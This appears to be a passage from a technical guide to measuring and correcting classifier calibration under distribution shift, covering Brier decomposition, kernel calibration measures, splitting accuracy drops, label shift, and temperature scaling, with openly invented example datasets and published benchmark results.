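| Brier score | 0.1119 | 0.1675 | 0.2156 | 0.2375 |

Replacing Source's confidences with a constant 0.852 would keep reliability at 0 but reduce resolution to 0, raising the Brier score from 0.1119 to 0.1261. Set C has better ECE and reliability than Set B but a worse Brier score, in line with its lower accuracy.

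The Brier score on its own is a poor test of calibration. Set A's score is about 50% higher than Source's because accuracy is lower, even though the classifier is calibrated on both. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic object to comparing calibration with proper scores because a model can do well on them by being accurate. They also cite earlier work showing that different proper scores can rank the same models differently. Publishing the three parts with the total addresses the first objection. But estimating reliability and resolution requires bins, and noise tends to inflate both, so small samples need a correction here too.

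### Measuring the curve without the scores

ECE, smooth ECE and reliability all depend on how often each confidence occurs, so they suit a user who wants the average calibration error over the cases the classifier is used on. But an analyst checking whether each confidence level still has the same accuracy as on the source data needs a measure that changes only when the accuracy-versus-confidence curve changes.

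Moskvichev and Sejdinovic compare two measures that differ in whether they give more weight to common forecasts. Both cover the whole list of probabilities and use a kernel to pool evidence from similar forecasts. The joint kernel calibration error, from earlier work by Widmann and colleagues, compares the frequency of each forecast-label pair with the frequency expected if the forecasts were correct, so it gives more weight to common forecasts. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic's conditional kernel calibration error compares each forecast with the probabilities of the labels given that forecast.

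In a small example from their paper, a classifier gives a positive answer a probability of 0.3 for one kind of input and 0.6 for another, while the true probability is 0.5 for both. If the first kind grows from 20% to 80% of the inputs, the joint measure rises from 0.016 to 0.052 and the ECE of the positive-class probability rises from 0.12 to 0.18, but the conditional measure stays at 0.1.

They also tested two ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet and a Vision Transformer, on 1,000 images whose brightness they changed from −50% to +50% in steps of 10%. The joint measure changed with brightness, and the classifier that scored better on it differed between levels. The conditional measure hardly changed, and by that measure the Vision Transformer was better calibrated at every level. They did not compute ECE in this test because binning the probabilities of 1,000 classes would have required far too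 many bins.

The steady result is good evidence for the conditional measure only if the classifiers' calibration was also steady. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic expected it to be, reasoning that a change in brightness should alter which forecasts occur but not how often each forecast is right, but they did not check this separately. Ovadia and colleagues found that calibration got worse as they distorted images. If darkening an image has the same effect, a measure that hardly changes is failing to detect a real change in calibration. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic's simulated test is more convincing because each forecast corresponds to a single input value, so a change in the mix of inputs cannot alter the true curve. In that test, the conditional measure stayed level while ECE and the joint measure varied.

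For confidence alone, computing ECE with the same bin weights for every dataset gives a similar comparison without kernels. With Source's shares as weights, Set C's ECE becomes 0.141, the same as Set B's, as it should be, since their curves are identical. The method needs enough shifted examples in every heavily weighted bin. Half of Set C's result depends on its 200 answers at 0.95, and without them the calculation would be impossible.

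### Numbers to print beside the plots

The most useful numbers are the sample size, accuracy and mean confidence, because they don't depend on bins and the difference between accuracy and mean confidence gives the signed gap. ECE should come with the number and type of bins and the average ECE that a calibrated classifier would get on the same confidences. The analyst should add the ECE with source weights when comparing datasets, and the Brier score with its three parts when comparing classifiers. MCE is worth including only with the number of answers in its bin.

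The summary numbers have to be computed on labelled shifted data. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) computed ECE, MCE and many other measures on training images, then tested how well these measures predicted which networks would have the largest gap between training accuracy and accuracy on corrupted images. No family of measures was reliable in all settings.

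For Set C, the line under the plots might give the number of examples (1,000), accuracy (0.630), mean confidence (0.750), ECE with five bins (0.120), ECE with Source's weights (0.141) and Brier score (0.2375). It might also note that noise alone would be expected to produce a five-bin ECE of about 0.022.

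## Telling kinds of shift apart

An analyst can judge which kinds of shift are more likely from the combination of changes in the two plots. This rarely leaves only one explanation, so the analyst usually needs a further check, such as a separate curve for each predicted class.

### Reading the plots together

On Set A, the confidences are lower than on Source, but the curve stays on the diagonal. The classifier makes more mistakes, and its confidence drops to match. The most likely cause is covariate shift towards harder kinds of input that the source data already contained, such as more road signs photographed at dusk. The classifier doesn't need recalibration, but more of its answers will fall below any fixed confidence threshold.

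On Set B, the score distribution stays the same and the curve drops. Concept shift produces this pattern if the mix of inputs hasn't changed, because a fixed classifier gives the same input the same confidence even if its correct label has changed. But the pattern doesn't prove concept shift, because the inputs may have changed to a new kind that happens to get the same spread of confidences.

On Set C, both plots change. Accuracy falls by 0.222 and mean confidence by 0.102, less than half as much. Inputs unlike the training data often have this effect, as Hekler and colleagues' corrupted images did. But two unrelated changes, such as harder inputs and more careless labelling, could together produce the same pair of plots.

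### Splitting a drop in accuracy

The first section split Set C's drop differently depending on which plot changed first. Average weights remove this dependence. The method comes from demography, where Kitagawa introduced it in 1955 to separate differences in death rates at each age from differences in age structure. Riffe, Tursun-zade and Trias Llimós (2024), in *Arriaga meets Kitagawa. Life expectancy decomposition with population subgroups*, apply the same formulas to the gap in life expectancy between Spanish women and men, whose levels of education differ. For a classifier, confidence takes the place of education:

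score part = sum over p of (new share − old share) × average of the two accuracies at p

curve part = sum over p of (new accuracy − old accuracy) × average of the two shares at p.

The analyst sorts both datasets into the same bins, finds each bin's share and accuracy in each dataset, and then multiplies and adds. From Source to Set C, this gives:

| Confidence | Change in share | Average accuracy | Score part | Change in accuracy | Average share | Curve part |
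|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | +0.16 | 0.525 | +0.0840 | −0.05 | 0.12 | −0.0060 |
| 0.65 | +0.10 | 0.600 | +0.0600 | −0.10 | 0.15 | −0.0150 |
| 0.75 | +0.04 | 0.675 | +0.0270 | −0.15 | 0.18 | −0.0270 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0.775 | 0 | −0.15 | 0.20 | −0.0300 |
| 0.95 | −0.30 | 0.875 | −0.2625 | −0.15 | 0.35 | −0.0525 |
| Total | | | −0.0915 | | | −0.1305 |

The totals add up to −0.222, the whole change in accuracy. Each is the average of the results from the two orders.

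The curve part can be interpreted row by row. For example, the answers at 0.95 account for 40% of it. Riffe and colleagues warn that the composition part, here the score part, is meaningful only as a total. Its first row seems to show that extra answers at 0.55 raised accuracy by 0.084, which makes no sense when accuracy at that level is so low. The shares must add up to 1, so extra answers at one level always replace answers at another. So subtracting 0.75 from every average accuracy would leave the total at −0.0915 but change the first row from 0.084 to −0.036.

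The two parts can also have opposite signs and partly cancel. Suppose the data shifted from resembling Set A to resembling Set B. Accuracy would fall by only 0.039, from 0.750 to 0.711, but the score part would be +0.0915 and the curve part −0.1305. Someone who monitored only accuracy would see the small decline and miss a large loss of calibration. *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components* (Vaupel and Canudas Romo, 2002) gives a real example of cancelling. Between 1991 and 1997, the overall death rate in the Netherlands rose slightly because the population's age structure changed, even though death rates at given ages fell on average.

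The split depends on the bins. If one bin covered all confidences, its share would be 1 in both datasets, and the whole drop would count as a change in the curve. With two bins divided at 0.8, the curve part of the change from Source to Set A is −0.030, even though the classifier is calibrated on both. Each bin should therefore be narrow enough that confidences don't move much inside it, and it also needs to contain answers from both datasets.

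Both parts are estimates. With samples of 1,000, the part of Set C's drop due to the change in the curve has a standard error of about 0.02, so it is much larger than chance would plausibly explain. An analyst can estimate this error by resampling each dataset many times with replacement, repeating the split on each pair of samples, and measuring how much the results vary.

The split describes a change without identifying its cause. The Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* uses poverty to show how this kind of split differs from regression. Race may strongly predict who is poor in any one year, even if changes in racial composition contribute little to the difference in poverty rates between two years. Similarly, confidence predicts which answers are right on both Source and Set B, but the score part of the drop between them is zero.

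The two parts also do not correspond to covariate shift and concept shift. In the example of daytime and night photographs, a change in the mix of inputs lowered the curve, so the split would attribute that whole effect to the curve part.

### Comparing similar inputs

An analyst who has the inputs as well as the confidences can separate these causes more directly. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare a classifier's performance across the two datasets on inputs that are common in both. If the classifier does worse on the shifted data even for those inputs, the relation between input and label has changed.

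Their method first trains a second classifier to tell which dataset an input came from. Examples that this classifier can't place confidently are the ones the datasets share. If p(x) and q(x) are the densities of an input in the source and shifted data, the shared distribution has a density proportional to

p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

which is large only where both are large. The analyst reweights each dataset to match this distribution and computes four accuracies: on the source data, on the reweighted source data, on the reweighted shifted data and on the shifted data. The step between the two reweighted accuracies measures the change in labels for similar inputs. The first and last steps measure the effect of the change in inputs.

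Cai and colleagues tested the method on changes whose cause they knew. They trained a classifier to predict employment from census data for West Virginia, but left out education. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. The method attributed 6.29 percentage points of the drop to labels (standard error about 1 point), and 0.78 and 1.35 points to the two changes in inputs. A new classifier trained on the West Virginia data with education included reached 70% accuracy in Maryland.

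A second test used a classifier trained only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to the general population. The method attributed 17.21 points to inputs that were rare or absent in training and almost nothing to the other two terms. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

The Maryland result also shows how hard it is to separate concept shift from a changed mix of groups. Without the education variable, people with identical records have different chances of employment in the two states, which is concept shift by definition. Once the records include education, much of the change becomes a difference in the mix of people. The correct description depends on which variables the input contains, so a reported "concept shift" may mean only that nobody recorded the relevant variable.

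The choice of variables also affected their results on satellite images, where they compared inputs by the features each network had learned. For an ordinary network, almost all of the drop on later images came from changes in the features. A second network had learned features that looked alike in both periods, and 5.29 points of its drop came from a changed relation between features and labels. The total drop was about 7 points for both networks, so making the features look alike had mostly moved the drop from the term for changed features to the term for the changed relation.

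Confidence, or any other variable, can replace the inputs. With confidence, the shared distribution for the change from Source to Set C gives a curve part of −0.135 and two score parts that total −0.087, close to the −0.1305 and −0.0915 from average weights. This version has the advantage of giving no weight in the curve part to confidences found in only one dataset. But it still compares answers with the same confidence, which may come from very different inputs. The version that uses inputs fails if the two datasets share no kinds of input, since it has nothing to compare.

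### How label shift changes the curve

Label shift leaves a more specific pattern, which follows from Bayes' rule. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4. For a two-class task, Bayes' rule gives the odds that an input x is positive as

P(positive | x) / P(negative | x) = [P(x | positive) / P(x | negative)] × [P(positive) / P(negative)].

Label shift changes only the last factor, the class odds, because the inputs typical of each class stay the same. Therefore

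new odds = old odds × (new class odds / old class odds).

If positives fall from 50% of the data to 10%, the class odds fall from 1 to 1/9. A calibrated score of 0.8 for the positive class, which meant odds of 4 before the shift, now corresponds to odds of 4/9, or a probability of 0.31. A "negative" answer with confidence 0.8 gives the positive class a probability of 0.2. The odds of a positive fall from 1/4 to 1/36, so the answer is now right 97% of the time.

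A curve of top-class accuracy can hide this change completely. Suppose a classifier gives every answer with confidence 0.8 and labels 80% of each class correctly. On 1,000 examples from each dataset, the results are:

| Answer | Source: answers | Source: right | Shifted: answers | Shifted: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Positive" | 500 | 400 (80%) | 260 | 80 (31%) |
| "Negative" | 500 | 400 (80%) | 740 | 720 (97%) |
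| Both | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 1,000 | 800 (80%) |

Both top-class plots are the same before and after the shift. This also holds for a full range of confidences if the classes start out equally common and one class's scores mirror the other's. Overall accuracy doesn't change either, but more than two-thirds of the "positive" answers are now wrong.

A simulation in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, came close to this case. They trained small networks on equal numbers of two artificial classes and tested them on data in which the first class made up from 10% to 90%. Average accuracy stayed between 87.0% and 90.4%, but it could have been higher, because the correct threshold changes with the class frequencies. With 10% positives, an input needs an uncorrected score above 0.9 to be more likely positive than negative. At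 that mix, correcting the scores with the true class frequencies raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%.

If some classes are more common than others in the source data, label shift can also lower the top-class curve. Suppose flu rises from 10% of a clinic's coughing patients in summer to 50% in winter. "No flu" answers with confidence 0.8 are now right 31% of the time, and "flu" answers with the same confidence are right 97% of the time. Almost all the answers at that confidence may have been "no flu" in summer. If so, the accuracy for both answers combined falls well below 0.80, and the plot can resemble Set B's.

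The analyst should draw a separate curve for each predicted class, because label shift in a two-class task makes one class's answers less accurate and the other's more accurate. A stricter test plots the share of actual positives against the predicted probability of the positive class. If positives fall from 50% to 10% of the data, the formula predicts a share of 0.10 at a score of 0.5, 0.31 at 0.8, 0.50 at 0.9 and 0.92 at 0.99. If the measured points follow that curve, the new class frequencies are enough to explain the change, and correcting the scores should bring the points back to the diagonal. With more than two classes, the correction multiplies each class's probability by its new frequency divided by its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

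Label shift also implies that the scores of actual positives have the same distribution in both datasets, as do the scores of actual negatives. Roberts and colleagues propose measuring any difference with the earth-mover distance, which reflects how far the scores of one group would have to move to match those of another. In their illustration, the positives and negatives of the first dataset were only 0.04 apart, but the distance between the two datasets was 0.38 for each class, a difference that label shift alone could not produce.

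The odds formula can hold even when this test fails. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (Tasche, 2017) describes a broader kind of shift in which the inputs of both classes change but the ratio P(x | positive) / P(x | negative) stays the same for every input. The derivation above uses only that ratio, so the correction still works. An analyst who only wants usable probabilities can rely on the corrected curve and ignore the separate histograms.

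A quicker check is to compare the mean predicted probability of each class with the frequency of that class. *Shift Happens* (Heiser, Allikivi and Kull, 2021) uses this comparison to decide how to adjust predictions. In the table above, the mean predicted probability of "positive" on the shifted data is 0.356, but only 10% of the examples are positive. The check needs only the class totals, which a health service may have from past records even if it has no matching scans. But other kinds of shift can also cause a mismatch, so the check can't establish label shift on its own.

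Knowing how the data arise also helps. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, consider label shift a reasonable assumption when a disease causes the recorded features and its frequency varies between populations. The assumption fits less well when the features come first and the label is a later outcome, such as how long a patient survives. They also note that developers often train medical classifiers on more balanced classes than doctors will see. In those cases, label shift of a known size is present from the first day of use.

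### Unseen classes

If examples from unknown classes, which are always errors, make up a share u of the answers at some confidence, accuracy there becomes

(1 − u) × accuracy on the known classes.

The shape of the curve therefore depends on which confidences these examples get. Suppose 200 of them join Source's 1,000 examples, and the classifier gives 80 of them confidence 0.55, 60 confidence 0.65, 30 confidence 0.75, 20 confidence 0.85 and 10 confidence 0.95. Accuracy at those confidences becomes 0.18, 0.41, 0.63, 0.77 and 0.93. It falls sharply at low confidence and only slightly at high confidence, while the score distribution moves towards low confidence. Answers above a threshold of 0.9 would still be usable.

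If all 200 get confidence 0.95, the four lower points stay on the diagonal, but accuracy at 0.95 falls to 475/700, or 0.68. The share of examples at 0.95 rises from 50% to 58%. Overall accuracy is 0.71 in both cases, about the same as on Set B, but no threshold helps in this second case.

When inputs belong to none of the known classes, the confident errors usually fall in the few predicted classes that those inputs resemble, as when networks trained on digits read the letter I as a 1. Separate curves for each predicted class show which classes have these errors, so someone can then inspect the inputs. Labellers need a "none of these" option. Otherwise they have to assign each new input to a known class, and the result looks like careless labelling.

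Recalibration can lower the confidence at each level to match the current share of unknown inputs, but the recalibrated confidence will be wrong again when that share changes.

### Rival causes of a dropped curve

Vaupel and Canudas Romo list three explanations for a changed average: the data are wrong, the quantity itself has changed, or the composition of the population has changed. An accuracy-versus-confidence curve can drop for the same three reasons. The labels may be wrong, the classifier may be less accurate on each kind of input, or the mix of inputs or classes may have changed.

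Labelling errors can look very much like overconfidence. In a two-class task where a share e of the labels are wrong at random, an accuracy of a appears as

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a true accuracy of 0.95 appears as 0.86, while 0.55 appears as 0.54. The curve therefore drops most at high confidence, where users would find a real drop most worrying. Relabelling a sample shows whether the drop is real. On Set B, 100 of the 500 answers at 0.95 count as errors. If the classifier were still 95% accurate there, only about 25 of these would be real errors, so new labels should overturn about 30 in a random sample of 40 from the 100. The labellers shouldn't see the classifier's answer. They should also recheck some answers recorded as right, because correcting only the recorded errors can never lower the accuracy.

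If the new labels confirm the old ones, the errors are real. To test for concept shift, the labellers can then relabel a sample of source examples under the current rules. If many labels change, the classes have changed meaning since the builders collected the source data. Relabelling doesn't work for outcomes that nobody can judge from the input, such as whether a person has a job or a payment was fraudulent. For those, the analyst has to compare the outcomes of similar inputs, as Cai and colleagues do.

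Another possibility is covariate shift, where the labels follow the same rules but the classifier confidently misclassifies a new kind of input, such as scans from a new machine. Heiser and colleagues point out that this can harm any classifier that falls short of the best possible one. To check for it, the analyst can train a second classifier to tell the two datasets apart by their inputs, which can show whether they differ and which features distinguish them. In the test with young people, the most distinctive feature was age. The analyst can then draw one curve for the shifted examples that resemble source data and another for those that don't. If only the second curve drops, unfamiliar inputs are the likely cause. If the first drops as well, concept shift or an unrecorded variable is more plausible.

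To check for a changed mix of groups, the analyst draws each group's curve on both datasets. If neither the daytime curve nor the night curve has moved, the new mix explains the drop. The analyst can confirm this by weighting the source examples so that each group has the same share at each confidence as in the shifted data, which should reproduce the lower curve. This works only for groups recorded in the metadata. A change in the mix of unrecorded groups will look like concept shift, as education did in Maryland.

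Curves by predicted class and by group cost nothing if the metadata exist, so they are a sensible start. But all the checks that use accuracy rely on the labels, so it is worth relabelling a few dozen examples before retraining or recalibrating the classifier. Several causes may also be present at once, and a check that confirms one of them doesn't rule out the others. The main patterns and the next check for each are:

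| Pattern | Possible causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence falls, curve holds (Set A) | More hard inputs of a familiar kind | Compare the inputs; check coverage at the threshold in use |
| Confidence holds, curve drops (Set B) | Concept shift, labelling errors, confidently misread inputs, changed mix of groups | Split by group; relabel a sample |
| Confidence falls, curve drops (Set C) | Unfamiliar inputs, or two changes at once | Split the drop; draw separate curves for familiar and unfamiliar inputs |
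| One predicted class gets less accurate, the other more | Label shift | Correct the odds and redraw the curve |
| Curve collapses at one end, with errors in a few predicted classes | Unseen classes | Inspect those inputs, with "none of these" as a possible label |
| Neither plot changes | No harmful shift, or changes that cancel out | Draw curves by predicted class and by group |

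## When confidence is badly calibrated

When a classifier's accuracy-versus-confidence curve departs from the diagonal, users can no longer read its confidence as the probability that an answer is correct. Its more confident answers may still be more accurate than the others.

### What a threshold no longer promises

If a classifier is calibrated, at least 90% of its answers with confidence above 0.9 are right, apart from sampling noise. On Set B only 80% of them are right, which can make using the classifier worse than not having one. Suppose a wrong answer costs 10 units, and sending a case to a person, who always gets it right, costs 1. Accepting an answer that has probability p of being right costs 10(1 − p) on average, which is less than 1 if p is above 0.9. A user who trusts the confidence will therefore accept the 500 answers at 0.95 and send the other 500 cases to a person. Sending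 all the cases to a person would cost 1,000 units. The user's rule costs 25 × 10 + 500 = 750 units on Source, but 100 × 10 + 500 = 1,500 on Set B.

A stricter threshold wouldn't help on Set B, because even the most confident answers there are right only 80% of the time. It might help on other data, but the user would need labelled examples to find a threshold that works.

The same threshold also no longer gives a fair comparison between models. At a threshold of 0.9, an overconfident model accepts too many wrong answers, while an underconfident model that ranks its answers equally well sends many cases to human reviewers that it would have got right.

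The same problem arises between subsets. In the mixture of day and night photographs, answers with confidence 0.75 are right 90% of the time by day and 60% of the time at night. A user who accepts these answers gets errors four times as often at night.

### Temperature scaling step by step

The most common correction is temperature scaling, which divides all of a classifier's raw scores, or logits, by one positive number T. The analyst first sets aside labelled examples that the classifier did not see in training and records the logits z for each. For a trial value of T, the analyst divides the logits by T, applies the softmax and computes the log loss:

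L(T) = −(1/n) × sum over i of log(probability that softmax(zᵢ/T) gives to the correct label).

A computer searches for the T with the lowest loss. The system then divides the logits of every new input by that T. Because the method fits only one number, it needs few examples, and *Beyond Accuracy* used 400 images per dataset.

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and a temperature below 1 raises it. For example, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence from 0.67 to 0.51. The predicted class and the accuracy stay the same.

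With two classes, temperature scaling simply divides the log-odds of the answer by T. Suppose the invented examples come from a two-class task, and the analyst fits T on the 1,000 labelled examples of Set B. The lowest loss is at T = 2.14, which changes the confidences as follows:

| Original confidence | Scaled confidence | Accuracy on Set B | Accuracy on Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
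| 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The ECE on Set B falls from 0.141 to 0.010. The same T lowers the ECE on Set C, which has the same curve, from 0.120 to 0.016. But on Source, where the classifier was already calibrated, it makes the classifier badly underconfident, with an ECE of about 0.14. Fitting T on Source instead would have given T = 1 and left Set B's confidences unchanged. How well a temperature works therefore depends on how closely the data used to fit it matches the data the classifier is later used on.

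With two classes, temperature scaling keeps the order of the confidences, because each one depends only on the difference between the two logits. With three classes, a single temperature can sometimes change the order, as the earlier example shows, although Bahi writes that it can't.

A single temperature also can't correct answers that have the same confidence when some are overconfident and others underconfident. After the label shift described earlier, "positive" answers with confidence 0.8 were right 31% of the time and "negative" ones 97% of the time. Because the task has only two classes, any temperature gives both kinds of answer the same new confidence. The analyst has to correct the class odds instead.

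Other recalibration methods can fit more complicated curves. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function, and spline calibration fits a smooth curve. Ensemble temperature scaling blends the temperature-scaled probabilities with the original ones and with equal probabilities for all classes. In tests by Hekler and colleagues, isotonic regression and splines gave the lowest ECE on ImageNet. Temperature scaling and ensemble temperature scaling were more reliable on four sets of medical images, perhaps because some of those sets were small and a flexible curve can fit noise.

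### The 2019 comparison

Ovadia and colleagues tested whether corrections fitted on source data still work on shifted data. They applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths to the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images. They trained a text classifier on ten newsgroup topics and tested it on ten others, and trained a genomic classifier on ten classes of bacteria and tested it with 60 unseen classes mixed in. They also randomly replaced some of the categorical entries in Criteo, a dataset of 37 million examples for predicting clicks on online adverts.

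They compared plain networks and temperature-scaled ones with several methods that average many predictions, including MC-dropout and ensembles of ten networks. The ECEs over all the corrupted versions of each dataset were:

| Data | Plain | Temperature scaling | MC-dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.110 |
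| ImageNet, median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.109 | 0.053 |
| Criteo, median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.085 | 0.100 |
| Criteo, upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.116 | 0.141 |

On images, temperature scaling reduced calibration error but left it large on the worst quarter of the corrupted sets, where the ensembles had their greatest advantage. On CIFAR-10, MC-dropout had a slightly lower median error than the ensembles but a much higher upper quartile, so someone comparing only medians would have chosen the method that does worse under strong corruption.

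On Criteo, scaling made the ECE worse, and the ensembles' ECE was no better than the plain network's. But the ensembles had better Brier scores than the other methods at most strengths of shift, mainly because of the reliability part of the score. Reliability also measures calibration, so ECE and reliability gave conflicting results about how well calibrated the ensembles were.

Extra weights alone don't explain the ensembles' success on images. Networks with twice as many filters were neither more accurate nor better calibrated under medium or strong corruption. Varying only the last layer didn't help either. With dropout in the last layer alone, the median ECE on CIFAR-10 was 0.136, slightly worse than the plain network's.

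None of the methods handled unseen classes well. On the genomic mixture, even the best method was less than 65% accurate on answers given with at least 0.9 confidence, although the classifiers got about 80% of the familiar bacteria right. The exact figure depends on the mixture, as it did with the digits and letters, but a user who relied on the threshold would have been misled with any of the methods.

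The best method also varied between datasets. Stochastic variational inference, which learns a distribution for each weight instead of a single value, did best under strong shift on MNIST digits. The researchers couldn't get it to work well on ImageNet, and on Criteo its median ECE was 0.254.

### Architectures that stay better calibrated

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found less cause for concern in newer models. Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, two families that don't use convolutions (the small sliding filters that ResNets are built from), were among the most accurate and best calibrated on ImageNet. Their calibration also declined more slowly than that of other families as corruption increased. Larger models tended to be slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones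 on clean images but better calibrated on strongly corrupted ones.

The amount of training data did not explain the differences. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of one ResNet pre-trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. They used temperature scaling to remove general overconfidence or underconfidence, which can hide other differences between models. After scaling, the ECEs were 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185.

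Ovadia and colleagues concluded that good calibration on source data does not usually carry over to shifted data. Minderer and colleagues found that it mostly did in their tests, where the models with the best combination of accuracy and calibration on ImageNet were also the best on several shifted datasets. The two results are compatible because the first comes from comparing correction methods on the same kind of network and the second from comparing different kinds of network. A method that adjusts confidence to match source accuracy can give excellent calibration on source data without making the network more robust.

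Later evidence suggests that the second pattern is not general either. *Beyond Accuracy* ranked 16 networks by ECE on clean satellite images and again under grade-3 cloud. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A single correlation from only 16 networks is imprecise, but the correlation fell as severity increased for all three kinds of corruption tested.

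Minderer and colleagues also asked whether a user should prefer the more accurate of two models or the better calibrated one. They compared two ResNets in a system that can decline to answer for a fixed penalty. One had an error rate 0.08 lower, and the other had an ECE 0.009 lower. The more accurate model had the lower total penalty as long as the system declined no more than 70% of cases. This is good evidence that a small difference in ECE matters less than a large difference in accuracy, but it doesn't show that gaps as large as Set B's are harmless.

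### How scaling can make calibration worse

Hekler and colleagues found the newer image models underconfident on ImageNet, which changes the effect of both shift and scaling. The signed gap, mean confidence minus accuracy, makes this easier to follow. Here is an invented model that starts out underconfident. Its builders fit a temperature below 1 on source data, which raises its confidence everywhere:

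| Data | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Signed gap | Scaled confidence | Signed gap after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.86 | 0.77 | −0.09 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Mild shift | 0.75 | 0.69 | −0.06 | 0.79 | +0.04 |
| Strong shift | 0.50 | 0.52 | +0.02 | 0.62 | +0.12 |

Without scaling, accuracy falls faster than confidence and the gap moves from −0.09 through 0 to +0.02. The model's original underconfidence offsets the effect of the shift, so the model appears better calibrated as the data get harder. Scaling removes this underconfidence, so the shift immediately makes the model overconfident. If the gap has the same sign at every confidence level, its size equals the ECE. Scaling therefore helps under the mild shift, lowering the ECE from 0.06 to 0.04, but hurts under the strong one, raising it from 0.02 to 0.12.

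Scaling fitted on clean images made EVA, one of the newer models, worse calibrated on corrupted ImageNet images. It raised EVA's expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.018 at the second-strongest corruption level and by 0.034 at the strongest. Isotonic regression, splines and ensemble temperature scaling also left EVA worse calibrated than no correction at both levels.

On clean images, temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's expected calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016, while a Vision Transformer's fell only from 0.038 to 0.021. Most of ConvNeXt's error was therefore a general underconfidence that a single temperature could correct. Scaling also improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs that researchers collected in the same way as the originals. It worsened calibration on ImageNet-A, which contains photographs selected because a ResNet misclassified them.

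For an overconfident model, the fitted temperature is above 1 and lowers confidence on all data. Shift usually adds more overconfidence, so the correction is in the right direction but too small. The CIFAR-10 results of Ovadia and colleagues fit this pattern. Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling improved the calibration of an older ResNet and the Vision Transformer on both ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A. The harm on Criteo may mean that the fitted temperature there was below 1.

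An analyst can check for this risk before deployment by looking at the fitted T. If T is below 1, the correction raises confidence and will probably add to the overconfidence that a strong shift causes. This alone doesn't justify leaving the model unscaled, because even under severe shift, the newer models had lower ECEs after recalibration than the older ones did.

On medical images, convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, the reverse of what Minderer and colleagues found on ImageNet. Hekler and colleagues took networks pre-trained on ImageNet and trained them further on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal scans. On all four, the convolutional networks (ResNet and ConvNeXt) were also more accurate than the transformers (Vision Transformer and BEiT). Minderer and colleagues had suggested that omitting convolutions might itself improve calibration,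 but that now seems doubtful as a general rule.

When Hekler and colleagues corrupted the skin photographs, the ECE rose along with the error rate for every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. The same architectures had behaved differently on ImageNet, so the researchers attribute the difference to training, especially pre-training on huge numbers of similar images. They did not vary training and architecture separately, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

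### Tests from 2026

The satellite experiments in *Beyond Accuracy* used large pre-trained networks and trained only a final layer for each task. Under grade-3 cloud, scaling fitted on clean images raised the average ECE of networks pre-trained on ordinary photographs only slightly, from 0.241 to 0.251. The average for networks pre-trained on satellite images changed about as little.

These averages combine large effects in opposite directions. At the heaviest cloud, scaling lowered one network's ECE by 0.057 and raised Swin-Tiny's by 0.083. Swin-Tiny had the highest ECE on clean images (0.064) and the lowest under grade-3 cloud before scaling (0.09), as expected of a model that is initially underconfident.

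Ensembles of five final layers helped some networks considerably and others not at all. For the Prithvi network, the ensemble reduced ECE by 0.026 at grade 3 but increased it by 0.027 at grade 5. All five members used the same features from the same pre-trained network, so only their final layers could make their predictions differ. Ovadia and colleagues' ensembles consisted of separately trained networks, which may explain why they worked better.

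Replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process, which represents uncertainty about the classifier itself, roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud. But it tripled the expected calibration error (ECE) on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. Calibration would therefore be worse overall for a user whose images rarely contain heavy cloud.

Some networks may be overconfident because their features barely change when the image does. Corruption changed the features of the satellite-trained networks less than those of the others, so the final layer's confidence may have fallen less. In about 14% of the satellite-trained networks' answers, the features changed by more than the median but the network chose the wrong class with confidence above 0.9, compared with 6% for the others. This evidence is correlational, and one satellite-trained network with similarly stable features was the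 least overconfident of all.

Bahi's graph experiments separate a poor temperature from a poor method. He added noise to the features of five real graphs and compared the ECE without scaling, with a T fitted on source labels, and with a T fitted on labels from the shifted graph:

| Graph | No scaling | T from source labels | T from shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| roman-empire | 0.145 | 0.206 | 0.022 |
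| amazon-ratings | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.024 |
| tolokers | 0.132 | 0.052 | 0.015 |
| minesweeper | 0.123 | 0.072 | 0.020 |
| questions | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.007 |

The source temperature improved calibration on four graphs and worsened it on one. With the right labels, a single temperature, T, was enough on all five. Bahi also tried to choose T without labels by estimating accuracy from the network's own behaviour. On amazon-ratings, the estimate was 0.81 when the true accuracy was 0.38, and the ECE rose from 0.085 to 0.432.

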